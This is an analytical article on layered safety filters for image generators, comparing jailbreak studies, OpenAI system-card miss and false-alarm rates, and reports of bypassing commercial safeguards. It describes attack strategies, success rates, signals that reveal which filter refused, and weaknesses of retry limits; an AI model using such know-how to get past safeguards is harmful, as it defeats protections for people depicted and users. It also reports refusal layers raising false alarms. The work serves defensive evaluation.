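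Many pipelines probably reveal accidentally which filter refused a request. Response time is one clue, because a prompt filter can refuse before image generation starts, while a safety checker can refuse only after the image is made. Returning a black image instead of an error message also shows which filter refused. In tests on language-model safeguards, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reported a 71% success rate when the attacker could tell which stage had blocked a request, and 33% for an attack transferred from a substitute pipeline without that information.

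Giving every refusal the same wording and delay would remove much of the signal. It would also leave an honest user unsure whether to change the request or try again.

### The price in false alarms

Either filter can block a request, so adding a second filter can raise the false alarm rate but can't lower it. If the filters block shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless requests, together they block f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both would block. If each filter blocks 2% of harmless requests, the combined rate ranges from 2% with complete overlap to 4% with none, and is 3.96% if the filters are independent.

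Overlap therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. A defender wants the filters to miss different harmful attempts, but wants any harmless requests they block to be the same ones. The two overlaps are measured on different sets of requests, and a pair of filters can do well on one and badly on the other.

Because most requests are harmless, even a low false alarm rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. A filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones would let through 1,000 harmful requests and block 19,800 harmless ones. Adding a second filter with the same rates has these effects.

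| Overlap in misses | Harmful requests that still pass | Extra harmful requests stopped | Most extra false alarms | False alarms per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 900 | 19,800 | up to 22 |
| Covariance of 0.04 | 500 | 500 | 19,800 | up to 40 |

Whether it is acceptable to refuse 40 users to stop one harmful picture depends on the picture. An operator might accept far more refusals to stop sexual images of children, and far fewer to stop a cartoon with some blood in it.

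Two filters should also be compared with a single, stricter filter that has the same total rate of false alarms. If the operator is willing to refuse 4% of harmless requests, it could lower the first filter's threshold until that filter alone refuses 4% of them. The filter would then miss less than 10% of harmful requests. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where the money for a second version could pay for more work on the first.

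Suppose the operator still wants to block only 2% of harmless requests, and so sets each of the two filters to block 1%. Each filter is then more lenient and misses, say, 15% of harmful attempts. If the misses are independent, 2.25% of harmful attempts get past both filters, well below one filter's 10%. If half of the misses coincide, 7.5% get past both. If four fifths coincide, 12% do, which is worse than using one filter.

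## What have tests of complete pipelines measured?

Several recent studies have put a prompt filter and a safety checker in one pipeline and counted the prompts that got past both. Their results depend heavily on the quality of the prompt filter, and most of the studies count something other than joint misses.

### The same attacks behind two prompt filters

Liu and colleagues published TCBS-Attack in 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. They compared it with nine other automated attacks and with I2P, a set of human-written prompts. Each attack supplied 200 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in checker. They tested every set with each of two prompt filters, Detoxify and NSFW-text-classifier, the second of which looks for sexual and other unsuitable text. The table gives some of the results, with Q16 as the judge. SneakyPrompt is an earlier attack, and DACA splits a request into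 innocent-sounding parts.

| Prompts | Passed NSFW-text-classifier | ASR-4 | Passed Detoxify | ASR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 5.5% | 3.0% | 58.0% | 29.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 19.0% | 10.0% | 55.5% | 38.5% |
| I2P (human-written) | 47.0% | 19.5% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| DACA | 60.0% | 20.5% | 98.5% | 41.0% |
| TCBS-Attack | 45.0% | 29.5% | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Average of all 11 sets | 25.4% | 13.2% | 72.8% | 38.4% |

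Changing the prompt filter while keeping the same image safety checker cut MMA-Diffusion's success rate by a factor of ten. In the original MMA-Diffusion study, a word list added almost no protection beyond the checker's, but the attacker knew the list. A good trained classifier is a much better first filter if the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

Across all 11 sets, the stricter filter reduced both the share of prompts that passed and the success rate by a factor of about 2.9. Of the prompts that passed, 52% succeeded with NSFW-text-classifier and 53% with Detoxify, so blocking more prompts in this pipeline seems to have reduced success roughly in proportion. The average shows no sign that the stricter filter left mainly tame prompts, which would produce fewer harmful pictures, or mainly well-disguised ones, which might be harder for the checker to catch, although individual attacks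 vary.

The human-written I2P prompts are a useful baseline because nobody had adapted them to these filters. With Detoxify in place, 40.0% of them still succeeded, a higher rate than five of the ten automated attacks achieved. Much of the attacks' apparent success against Detoxify may therefore come from its ordinary miss rate. The comparison is inexact because the I2P prompts ask for different pictures. A better control would be the success rate of the unaltered target prompts, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

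### Why the bypass rates can't be multiplied

In the same results, 45.0% of TCBS-Attack's prompts passed NSFW-text-classifier and 82.0% of its images passed the checker. The product of these rates is 36.9%, higher than the 29.5% that succeeded, which might seem to show that the two filters are not independent and tend to catch different attempts.

But a bypass rate also counts harmless pictures, so it can't replace the miss rate in the joint-miss formula. Suppose 100 prompts produce 30 harmful pictures and 70 harmless ones. A checker that passes all the harmless pictures and 12 of the harmful ones has a bypass rate of 82% and a miss rate of 40%. If the prompts had produced 18 harmful pictures, a checker that caught all 18 and passed the other 82 would also have a bypass rate of 82%, but its miss rate would be zero.

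Harmless pictures were probably common in this test. With Detoxify, 92.5% of TCBS-Attack's prompts and 82.0% of its images passed. If the two figures describe the same attempts, at least 74.5% passed both checks. But Q16 judged only 22.0% harmful when each prompt had one image. Each prompt also gets four chances under ASR-4, while the image bypass rate counts single pictures.

*JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) better defines the rate for the image stage. The rate covers only prompts that have passed the prompt filter, and it counts a success only if a picture passes the checker and a separate detector classifies it as harmful. The researchers made ten variants of each of 200 requests and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with a text classifier and Stable Diffusion's checker. The JANUS attack got 94.25% of its prompts past the text classifier. Of those, 17.30% succeeded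 with one image and 46.65% with eight.

The prompt filter therefore stopped very little of this attack, and most failures came later. Those failures don't show how much the checker blocked, because a prompt also fails if it produces a harmless picture. Only 7.65% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed the same filter. That is close to the 5.5% for NSFW-text-classifier and supports the finding that a suitable classifier stops most of MMA-Diffusion's prompts.

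Zheng and colleagues define the overall success rate as the product of the two stages' success rates. For JANUS with eight images, the product is 44.0%, close to the 43.15% they report. For QFA, one of the comparison attacks, it is 10.6%, but they report 25.30%. Their headline comparison uses the higher figure, so either the lead over QFA is larger than they claim or one of QFA's stage rates is wrong. Their text also gives 6.20% as JANUS's overall success rate on Midjourney, but their table lists that figure as the image-stage rate and 2.59% as the overall rate.

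### What an attacker gains by aiming at both filters

Liu and colleagues also tested how much TCBS-Attack benefited from taking account of each filter. They used NSFW-text-classifier, with Q16 as the judge.

| Filters the attack took into account | Prompts that passed the prompt filter | Images that passed the checker | ASR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.0% | 79.0% | 12.5% |
| Safety checker only | 24.5% | 81.5% | 13.5% |
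| Prompt filter only | 38.5% | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| Both | 45.0% | 82.0% | 29.5% |

The rise in success from 12.5% to 29.5% is too large to be chance with 200 prompts, and most of it came from taking account of the prompt filter. Taking account of the checker alone added one percentage point, or two prompts. The attack that took account of both had a success rate six points higher than the one that took account of only the prompt filter, a difference that could plausibly be chance.

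The share of images that passed the checker hardly changed, perhaps because the checker already let most of them through. The test therefore doesn't show how well the attack would adapt to a checker that blocked more images.

The full attack made an average of 532 queries per target, with a limit of 1,000. In a smaller test with a limit of 100, it still succeeded on 60.0% of targets. That test used only prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the main results, but it suggests that a limit of 100 would be too high to protect against the attack.

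### How much the judge changes the result

The two judges, Q16 and MHSC, can rank attacks or pipelines differently, so a reader can't correct for the gap between them on TCBS-Attack (52.5% against 31.0% with Detoxify) by applying a constant. The last two rows of the table use NSFW-text-classifier with two generators designed to suppress unsafe content, SafeGen and the SLD model that MMA-Diffusion also tested.

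| Attack and pipeline | ASR-4, Q16 | ASR-4, MHSC |
|---|---|---|
| TCBS-Attack, Detoxify | 52.5% | 31.0% |
| I2P (human-written), Detoxify | 40.0% | 29.0% |
| DACA, Detoxify | 41.0% | 11.0% |
| TCBS-Attack, SafeGen | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| TCBS-Attack, SLD | 9.0% | 17.0% |

TCBS-Attack beat the human-written prompts by 12.5 points when scored by Q16, but by two points, or four prompts out of 200, when scored by MHSC. DACA tied for fourth of the 11 sets by Q16 and came last by MHSC. An operator choosing between the two generators would prefer SLD based on Q16's figures and SafeGen based on MHSC's.

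Part of the reason is that judges recognise different kinds of harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested two image classifiers on harmful pictures in 14 categories. Q16 recognised 88.5% of the bloody pictures but only 10.5% of the sexually explicit ones, while a CLIP-based detector of sexual images recognised 2.2% of the bloody pictures and 97.8% of the sexually explicit ones. At those rates, a study of sexual requests that relied on Q16 alone would record most successful attacks as failures.

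Yet in the original MMA-Diffusion tests, Q16 flagged at least one of four pictures for 84.90% of sexual prompts. Having four pictures per prompt would explain some of the difference, and the pictures were different too, but the two studies may also have set up Q16 differently. If so, a paper would need to report the judge's version and threshold as well as its name.

### A second filter for words, pictures or both

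Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, compared filters added to the same pipeline. They kept Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in image checker on throughout and added one of five other filters: two that examined the prompt, two that examined the picture, and a single classifier that examined both together. Even their "text" tests therefore included both a prompt filter and an image checker.

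The table gives success rates on the I2P prompts, with Q16 as the judge. CRACK is the paper's own attack. The last column averages the results for all seven attacks.

| Filter added to the built-in checker | CRACK | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 99.3% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 51.0% |
| Text classifier | 90.2% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 49.1% |
| Image classifier | 95.2% | 92.1% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
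| CLIP-based image classifier | 89.0% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| Joint text-and-image classifier | 83.0% | 46.6% | 12.0% | 39.0% |

On average, adding a text filter to the built-in checker helped more than adding another image filter. This fits the theory that a second filter is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first one's. The joint classifier did best overall, with a particularly large effect on MMA-Diffusion, but the text classifier was better against DACA, which succeeded 30.0% of the time against the joint classifier and only 3.6% against the text classifier.

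These differences may also reflect how strict each filter was. A fair comparison would set all five to the same false alarm rate. There is also no result for the built-in checker alone, so readers can use the table to rank the additions but can't tell how much any of them reduced attack success.

The paper's headline success rate of 99.63% comes from a different test, in which Wen and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had already succeeded. New attacks against the same filters succeeded 90.23% of the time. The 99.63% rate is surprising even for reused prompts, because in tests by Liu and colleagues, pictures from the same prompt often had different outcomes.

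The two studies' results differ even more for MMA-Diffusion. Both tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in checker and the same text classifier, and both used Q16 as the judge. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 3.0%, while Wen and colleagues report 61.2% on I2P and 77.3% on prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*. The studies used different target prompts, and the second may have allowed more attempts per target. Whatever the cause, the gap is too large to treat either study's results as the miss rate of that pair of filters, so comparisons within one study are safer.

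Wen and colleagues also report an average of six queries per prompt for CRACK, far below TCBS-Attack's 532. Based on their explanation, they appear to count evaluations by the attacker's own models as queries, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. If CRACK needs only six queries to the service, a limit on retries would do little to stop it.

Another test, by Wen and colleagues, comes closer to measuring how filters combine. They generated 10,000 random paraphrases of sexual prompts and counted those that passed the filters and still produced a picture resembling the request. The share was 12.3% with a text filter, 2.7% after they added an image filter, and 0.4% after they also added a filter that compares text and image. The image filter therefore let through about 22% of what had passed the text filter.

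Any falling series can be written as a series of multiplications, so their description of this decline as multiplicative doesn't show that the two filters are independent. That depends on how often the image filter alone lets through matching pictures, which they don't report. If it also let through 22%, the filters would be independent, but if it let through 10%, the text filter's misses would be harder than average for the image filter to catch. They also measured resemblance to the request instead of asking a judge whether the picture was harmful.

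Their theoretical argument contains a related mistake. They say that a prompt is less likely to pass both filters if the filters reject overlapping sets of prompts. Overlap makes this more likely, just as a positive covariance raises the joint miss rate.

### Three studies of DALL·E 3

Three of the studies tested the same two older attacks on DALL·E 3, which has its own hidden safeguards. The table gives ASR-4 for Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, and the range over two sets of prompts for Wen and colleagues.

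| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 70.0% | 21.0–25.3% | 0.28% |
| SneakyPrompt | 73.3% | 23.2–25.7% | 0.45% |
| The study's own attack | 73.3% | 43.6–49.0% | 1.33% |

MMA-Diffusion's success rate ranges from 0.28% to 70.0% against nominally the same product. Differences in the prompts explain part of this range. Liu and colleagues used 30 prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*, whose themes include politics and notable people as well as sexual content. Zheng and colleagues used 200 from a collection of user-written prompts for unsafe pictures. They also tested ten variants of each prompt and used a different detector to measure success. The product may also have changed between the studies.

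The test by Liu and colleagues is also too small to rank the attacks. TCBS-Attack and SneakyPrompt each succeeded on 22 of 30 prompts, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 88%. With MHSC as the judge, TCBS-Attack's success rate was 60.0%. The reported success rate for another attack, DiffZOO, was 73.3%, although only 70.0% of its prompts produced images. Under the paper's definitions, a prompt can't succeed without producing an image, so the two figures may come from separate runs.

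### Four filters on the same harmful prompts

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring overlap directly, using harmful prompts with no attack. They checked by hand that the prompts could produce the intended harm, and kept 6,432. Stable Diffusion 1.4 made two images for each prompt, and a vision-language model checked them for the specific harmful element that people had recorded for that prompt. The vision-language model was 91.8% accurate in a separate test on harmful pictures.

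Zhang and colleagues tested a keyword list, NSFW-text-classifier, the CLIP-based detector of sexual images, and Q16, first separately and then together. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one harmful image got through.

| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Sexual-image detector | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual content | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
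| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Theft and robbery | 72.7% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 68.2% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Company logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of 14 categories | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 8.9% |

The paper gives 17.0% as the average for the text classifier, but that repeats the figure for the last category, and the 14 figures actually average 24.7%. The classifier's figure of 11.0% for weapons and conflicts also looks wrong, because all four filters together let through 18.1% in that category, and adding filters can't let more through if any filter can block.

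Adding three filters to the keyword list reduced the average from 11.9% to 8.9%, so together they stopped only about a quarter of the harmful results that the list missed. Across all the prompts, the text classifier alone stopped more than two thirds of the harmful results, and Q16 alone stopped more than a third. The prompts that got past the list were therefore harder than average for the other filters to stop.

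Multiplying the figures makes more sense here than it did for TCBS-Attack, because they all count only harmful pictures. If the four filters had missed prompts independently within each category, about 2.3% would have got through on average. The measured share is nearly four times as high. The calculation is approximate because each prompt had two images, but the gap is large and suggests a positive covariance between the filters' misses.

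The overlap varied with the content. Q16 was fairly good at stopping bloody pictures, but nearly all of those that the keyword list missed also got past Q16 and the other two filters. Perhaps a prompt with no obvious word for blood tends to produce a less obviously bloody picture. For theft and robbery, the other filters stopped most of what the list missed. They stopped none of the logos that the list missed, probably because none of these filters was designed to detect logos.

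The keyword list has an unfair advantage in these results, because Zhang and colleagues built it from the same prompts they used to test it. It might also refuse many harmless requests, since it includes everyday words such as "cash" and "store", but the comparison used only harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for any pair of filters, so the table doesn't show the joint miss rate for an operator who uses both the text classifier and Q16.

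Which filter works best also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered the prompts with MMA-Diffusion, many got past the keyword list, but the text classifier stopped most of them. Prompts that a language model had reworded got past the text classifier much more often.

### Measurements still missing

None of these studies reports how many of the same harmful attempts the prompt filter misses, how many the safety checker misses, and how many both miss. To measure this, researchers would have to let the generator make a picture even when the filter blocks the prompt, record both decisions, and ask people to label the pictures. Liu and colleagues seem to have most of the necessary data already. Their image bypass rates are identical for the two prompt filters, which suggests they made pictures from all the prompts, including those a filter would have blocked.

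The sample would need to be larger than the usual 200 prompts. If two filters jointly miss 1% of attempts, a test of 200 would find about two such misses, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 3.6%. If they jointly miss 5%, the interval would be 2.4% to 9.0%. Because these intervals overlap, the test might not distinguish independent filters from filters that miss many of the same attempts. With 1,000 harmful attempts, the intervals would be about 0.5% to 1.8% and 3.7% to 6.5%, which do not overlap.

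An operator would also need to know how often each filter, and the pair together, wrongly blocks requests in a realistic sample of harmless ones. Testing the original requests, before any attack alters them, would separate those the filters already miss from those that get through because of the attack.

All four studies used text prompts without an uploaded image. No published test appears to give separate and joint miss rates for a trained prompt filter and a safety checker when the attacker can alter both the prompt and the uploaded image.

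## What do commercial image services stack, and how well does it hold?

Commercial services keep their filters hidden, so most of what outsiders know about the layers comes from the developers' own safety documents. OpenAI's are the most useful for judging how much a second filter helps, because one gives results with and without a layer, and another reports how many harmful pictures got past both a prompt filter and a safety checker.

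### From word lists to a reasoning monitor

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), DALL·E 3 accepted only text. OpenAI checked users' messages with trained classifiers and word lists, and ChatGPT rewrote requests before passing them on. Testers still obtained unwanted pictures by asking for something harmless that looks the same. OpenAI took this as a reason to use several layers of protection, and built a classifier to check the finished picture for sexually suggestive content.

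One early goal was to stop pictures of public figures. According to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, the combined layers cut such pictures to zero in a test with 500 synthetic prompts. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

OpenAI dropped the goal in March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o and began allowing pictures of adult public figures unless they opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's model-behaviour lead, explains the new approach as a move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. This changes what counts as a miss, so miss rates from 2023 and 2025 don't measure quite the same thing.

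GPT-4o also accepted uploaded pictures, which needed checks of their own. The table lists the layers that OpenAI describes for four versions.

| Version | Text | Uploaded pictures | Finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | Word lists, classifiers, ChatGPT refusals and rewriting | Not accepted | Classifier for suggestive content |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Chat model refusals, classifiers | Classifiers, matching against known abuse images, check for children | Child-abuse classifiers, reasoning monitor |
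| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Classifiers, reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Language-model policy checks, reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor, joint analysis with the prompt | Reasoning monitor |

The reasoning monitor is a model that takes text and images and is trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules. It can consider context that a CLIP-based checker with a fixed list of concepts would ignore. But in the 2026 versions the same monitor examines the text, the uploads and the result, so a subject it misjudges could pass all three checks. The separate checks before generation give some protection against that.

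OpenAI also bans or suspends accounts. If an upload matches a known image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI rejects it, reports it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and bans the account. Automated systems and human reviewers also go through past conversations for pictures that could help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Unlike the filters, a ban limits how many times an attacker can try.

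Google also publishes cards for its image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) that helped improve the model. The figures on Google's refusals come from outside tests, including those in which whether Gemini refused depended much more on the instruction than on the uploaded picture.

### The price of a cautious chat model

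In ChatGPT, the chat model processes a request first and can refuse to start the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the pipeline's performance with and without these refusals, while the prompt and output filters stayed active.

OpenAI ran the tests itself on three sets of requests. For the first, outside testers recruited through OpenAI's network and the company Scale AI wrote thousands of conversations meant to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI generated the second automatically and based the third on real-world scenarios. The table shows the published scores converted into failure rates.

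| Requests | Unsafe output: refusals off | Unsafe output: refusals on | False alarms: refusals off | False alarms: refusals on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' requests, the chat model stopped about a third of the unsafe outputs that the filters had let through, but more than doubled the false alarms. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable requests of this kind, adding it would prevent 16 unsafe outputs and refuse another 85 acceptable requests. Most real requests are harmless, so in ordinary use it could refuse many more acceptable requests for each unsafe output it prevents.

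For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, the chat model cut unsafe outputs from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised false alarms from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, where the filters were already stronger, unsafe outputs fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and false alarms rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. The fairest comparison would be with stricter versions of the existing filters, but OpenAI doesn't report those results.

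In the real-world results, ordinary-looking requests surprisingly produced more unsafe outputs than deliberate attacks did. OpenAI drew the examples from across its safety categories, so they may have been more sensitive than typical requests. The chat model stopped only about 4% of the unsafe outputs that remained. It may have refused few of these requests, or mostly ones that the filters would have blocked anyway, and the published figures fit both explanations.

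Checks on uploaded pictures also raised false alarms. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children, and enforced the rule with a classifier that it tested on nearly 4,000 pictures. The classifier caught 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children were something else. It recognised only 77.6% of the realistic pictures of adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some adults would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves.

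Some images cause harm that none of these layers can detect. OpenAI acknowledges that a picture can be used to bully someone in a way that only the victim would recognise, and relies on people to report such cases.

### How often both layers missed the same picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many harmful attempts the prompt filter and the safety checker each missed, and how many of the same attempts both missed. The academic tests of complete pipelines did not report this. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules and had a model grade each picture ten times. By consensus of those grades, 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out whether the prompt filter and the safety checker would each have caught them. The counts below come from the published totals.

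| | Safety checker caught it | Safety checker missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter caught it | 469 | 60 |
| Prompt filter missed it | 129 | 27 |

The prompt filter missed 22.8% of the harmful pictures, the safety checker missed 12.7%, and both missed 3.9%. If their misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 0.228 × 0.127, or 2.9%. The covariance is therefore about 0.01, compared with about 0.10 if the filter had also missed every picture the checker missed. Chance could just about explain the difference between 3.9% and 2.9%.

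Adding the safety checker to the prompt filter would stop 129 of the 156 harmful pictures (83%) that the filter missed. The checker caught 87% of all harmful pictures, so those the filter missed were only slightly harder than average for it to catch. OpenAI's layers come much closer to making independent mistakes than the four public filters tested by Zhang and colleagues, where joint misses were nearly four times as common as independence would predict.

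OpenAI used its own model to identify harmful pictures. If that model and the safety checker tend to miss the same harmful pictures, some were left out of the count of 685, and the true miss rates are higher. OpenAI used prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, but doesn't describe any attack that adapted to the filters' decisions. It also gives no separate results for edits of uploaded pictures.

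Of all 3,112 pictures, 27 (0.87%) were harmful and would have reached the user. An attacker who kept submitting new prompts like these, without learning from refusals, would need about 115 tries on average to get one harmful picture.

### A safer generator can leave the harder cases

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures where possible. This mode made far fewer harmful pictures, but the filters caught a smaller share of them.

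| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged harmful | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Harmful pictures that the prompt filter missed | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Harmful pictures that the safety checker missed | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Harmful pictures that both missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Harmful and undetected, out of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In thinking mode, the two filters' misses were almost exactly independent: multiplying their miss rates gives 12.0%, close to the share of harmful pictures that both missed. The mode behaved much more safely, but this hardly changed how many harmful pictures would have reached the user. If the filters had missed only 3.9% of harmful pictures, as in standard mode, about 0.26% of all pictures would have been harmful and undetected, less than a third of the actual rate.

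The model probably turned the obvious requests into safe pictures, so the remaining harmful pictures came from subtle ones, which the filters also had trouble catching. The generator's safety training is also a layer, and its failures seem to overlap with the filters' failures much more than the two filters' failures overlap with each other. OpenAI does not test this explanation, and the two modes may differ in other ways that matter, such as the kinds of harmful picture they produce. OpenAI also reran the same prompts to collect enough harmful pictures in thinking mode, so the evidence in that column is less varied than its size suggests.

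OpenAI summarises the two modes as 99.1% and 99.2% safe. Those totals are correct, but they don't show that the filters' joint miss rate was about three times as high in thinking mode.

### Sexual content against instructions for wrongdoing

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture in 1.09% of tests and Flare in 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 is nearly double the 0.87% from OpenAI's earlier test, because such rates depend on the test set as well as the model.

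We can learn more about the layers from the results by category. In this table for Sunburst, the last column is the number of unsafe pictures shown divided by the number either blocked or shown.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe attempts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
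| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

The filters had to block about nine tenths of the sexual prompts and almost never failed. They blocked far fewer of the wrongdoing prompts, mostly because the generator usually made something safe, but they let through more than a fifth of the remaining attempts. The percentages fit 1 failure out of 173 for sexual content and 7 out of 32 for wrongdoing, a difference too large to be chance even with such small numbers. If some blocked prompts would have produced a safe picture anyway, the filters' true miss rates are higher than the last column suggests.

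Outside evidence fits this pattern. A picture that helps with wrongdoing may look like an ordinary diagram or page of text. The TYPO attack, which Xie and colleagues published in July 2026, has the generator write harmful text into a picture. It succeeded in more than 90% of cases on GPT-Image-2, which appears to be the same model as Images 2.0. Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported that both layers together missed 3.9% of harmful pictures, but a joint miss rate applies only to the kinds of attack tested.

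OpenAI gives no false alarm rates for Images 2.0 or 2.5, so an outsider can't tell how many legitimate requests are refused to achieve the low miss rates. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), which covers the next version's launch on 4 November, reports OpenAI's figure of about 4 billion images a week. At that volume, the 0.7% false alarm rate in the 2025 real-world test would mean about 28 million wrongly refused requests a week. The true number is probably lower if the test prompts were more sensitive than average.

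### Low-effort attacks from outside

Commercial filters did much worse in a study of attacks that need no program and no knowledge of the filters. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote plain-language prompts that placed restricted content in a harmless-seeming context. They sorted the prompts into five strategies and made 150 attempts with each on four commercial systems. The table gives the success rates for the least and most successful strategies.

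| System | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50.0% | 71.3% |
| Sora | 49.3% | 74.0% |
| Grok | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen | 51.3% | 69.3% |

The study's headline figure of 74.47% comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion that is not in this table and that used four images per prompt and Q16. Mustafa and colleagues define success as an unsafe picture that gets past both filters, but it is unclear whether Q16 was used as the safety checker, to classify pictures as unsafe, or both. If Q16 was used only to classify the pictures, the test did not include a safety checker.

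The best-supported peak success rate against a commercial system is therefore 74.0%, on Sora (111 of 150 attempts, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 81%). For the most successful strategy, the differences between systems are small enough to be chance, so the study gives no good reason to prefer one provider's filters to another's.

How Mustafa and colleagues judged the commercial results matters more than the sampling error. They report using existing safety checkers and their own inspection, but they don't give their rules for deciding which pictures were harmful or say how often raters agreed. This gap is serious because a harmless-seeming context can sometimes make a picture acceptable. For example, OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic or fictional settings. Some of the attacks counted as successes may have produced pictures that the provider meant to allow, in which case no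 layer failed.

The published numbers also contain errors. Four of the 20 commercial success rates can't come from 150 attempts, because none corresponds to a whole number of successes. The reported averages for the five strategies on Stable Diffusion don't match the results they summarise, and one is 10 points too low. The model is version 1.4 in the text but 1.5 in the table.

These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for the whole result. Even if half of the successes were acceptable pictures, a quarter to more than a third of the attempts would still have worked, far above the 1% to 2% in OpenAI's own tests. The two kinds of test use different requests and judges, and OpenAI's may include many blunt requests that any filter would stop. Mustafa and colleagues chose wording that seemed likely to get through, as an attacker would.

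Like the earlier outside tests on Midjourney, Runway and DALL·E 3, this study doesn't show which hidden layer failed. To learn how much a second layer helped, a provider would have to run the outside testers' prompts through its own pipeline and record each layer's decision, as OpenAI did with its own prompts.

### Open requests and evaded filters

Grok is still the best-documented case of sexualised edits of real people. Users asked for these edits openly and X restricted them only afterwards, so the filters were probably absent or deliberately loose rather than evaded. It is unclear from the reports which was true. In either case, the incident doesn't show whether stacking filters helps, because a second filter with the same permissive rule would also have let the pictures through. An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026.

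ChatGPT offers a clearer example of evasion, though it comes from a security company's test, not reported abuse. In Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), researchers got around OpenAI's safeguards and produced images of real and fictitious people that could be manipulated into sexualised positions. Mindgard found the weakness on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. ChatGPT did have safeguards against the request, so the test is evidence that a determined user could get past the combined layers. It doesn't show how many attempts that took or how often it would work.

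## What makes a second filter worth more?

The share of harmful attempts that get past both filters equals the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their misses, and an attacker who can retry has more chances to succeed. A defender can therefore lower a miss rate, make the filters less likely to miss the same attempts, or limit what attackers gain from retrying. Most published defences lower a miss rate. Few researchers have tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it, and some report no false alarm rate.

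### Prompt filters that work on meaning

An attack prompt can avoid every listed word, but its embedding still has to encode the harmful request. *GuardT2I*, a 2024 conference paper by Yang, Gao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MMA-Diffusion, describes a filter that checks this embedding. A language model translates the embedding back into a plain sentence, and the filter blocks the request if that sentence contains a listed word or differs too much from what the user typed. A prompt about bread on a plate comes back almost unchanged, while a garbled attack prompt tends to come back as the hidden request.

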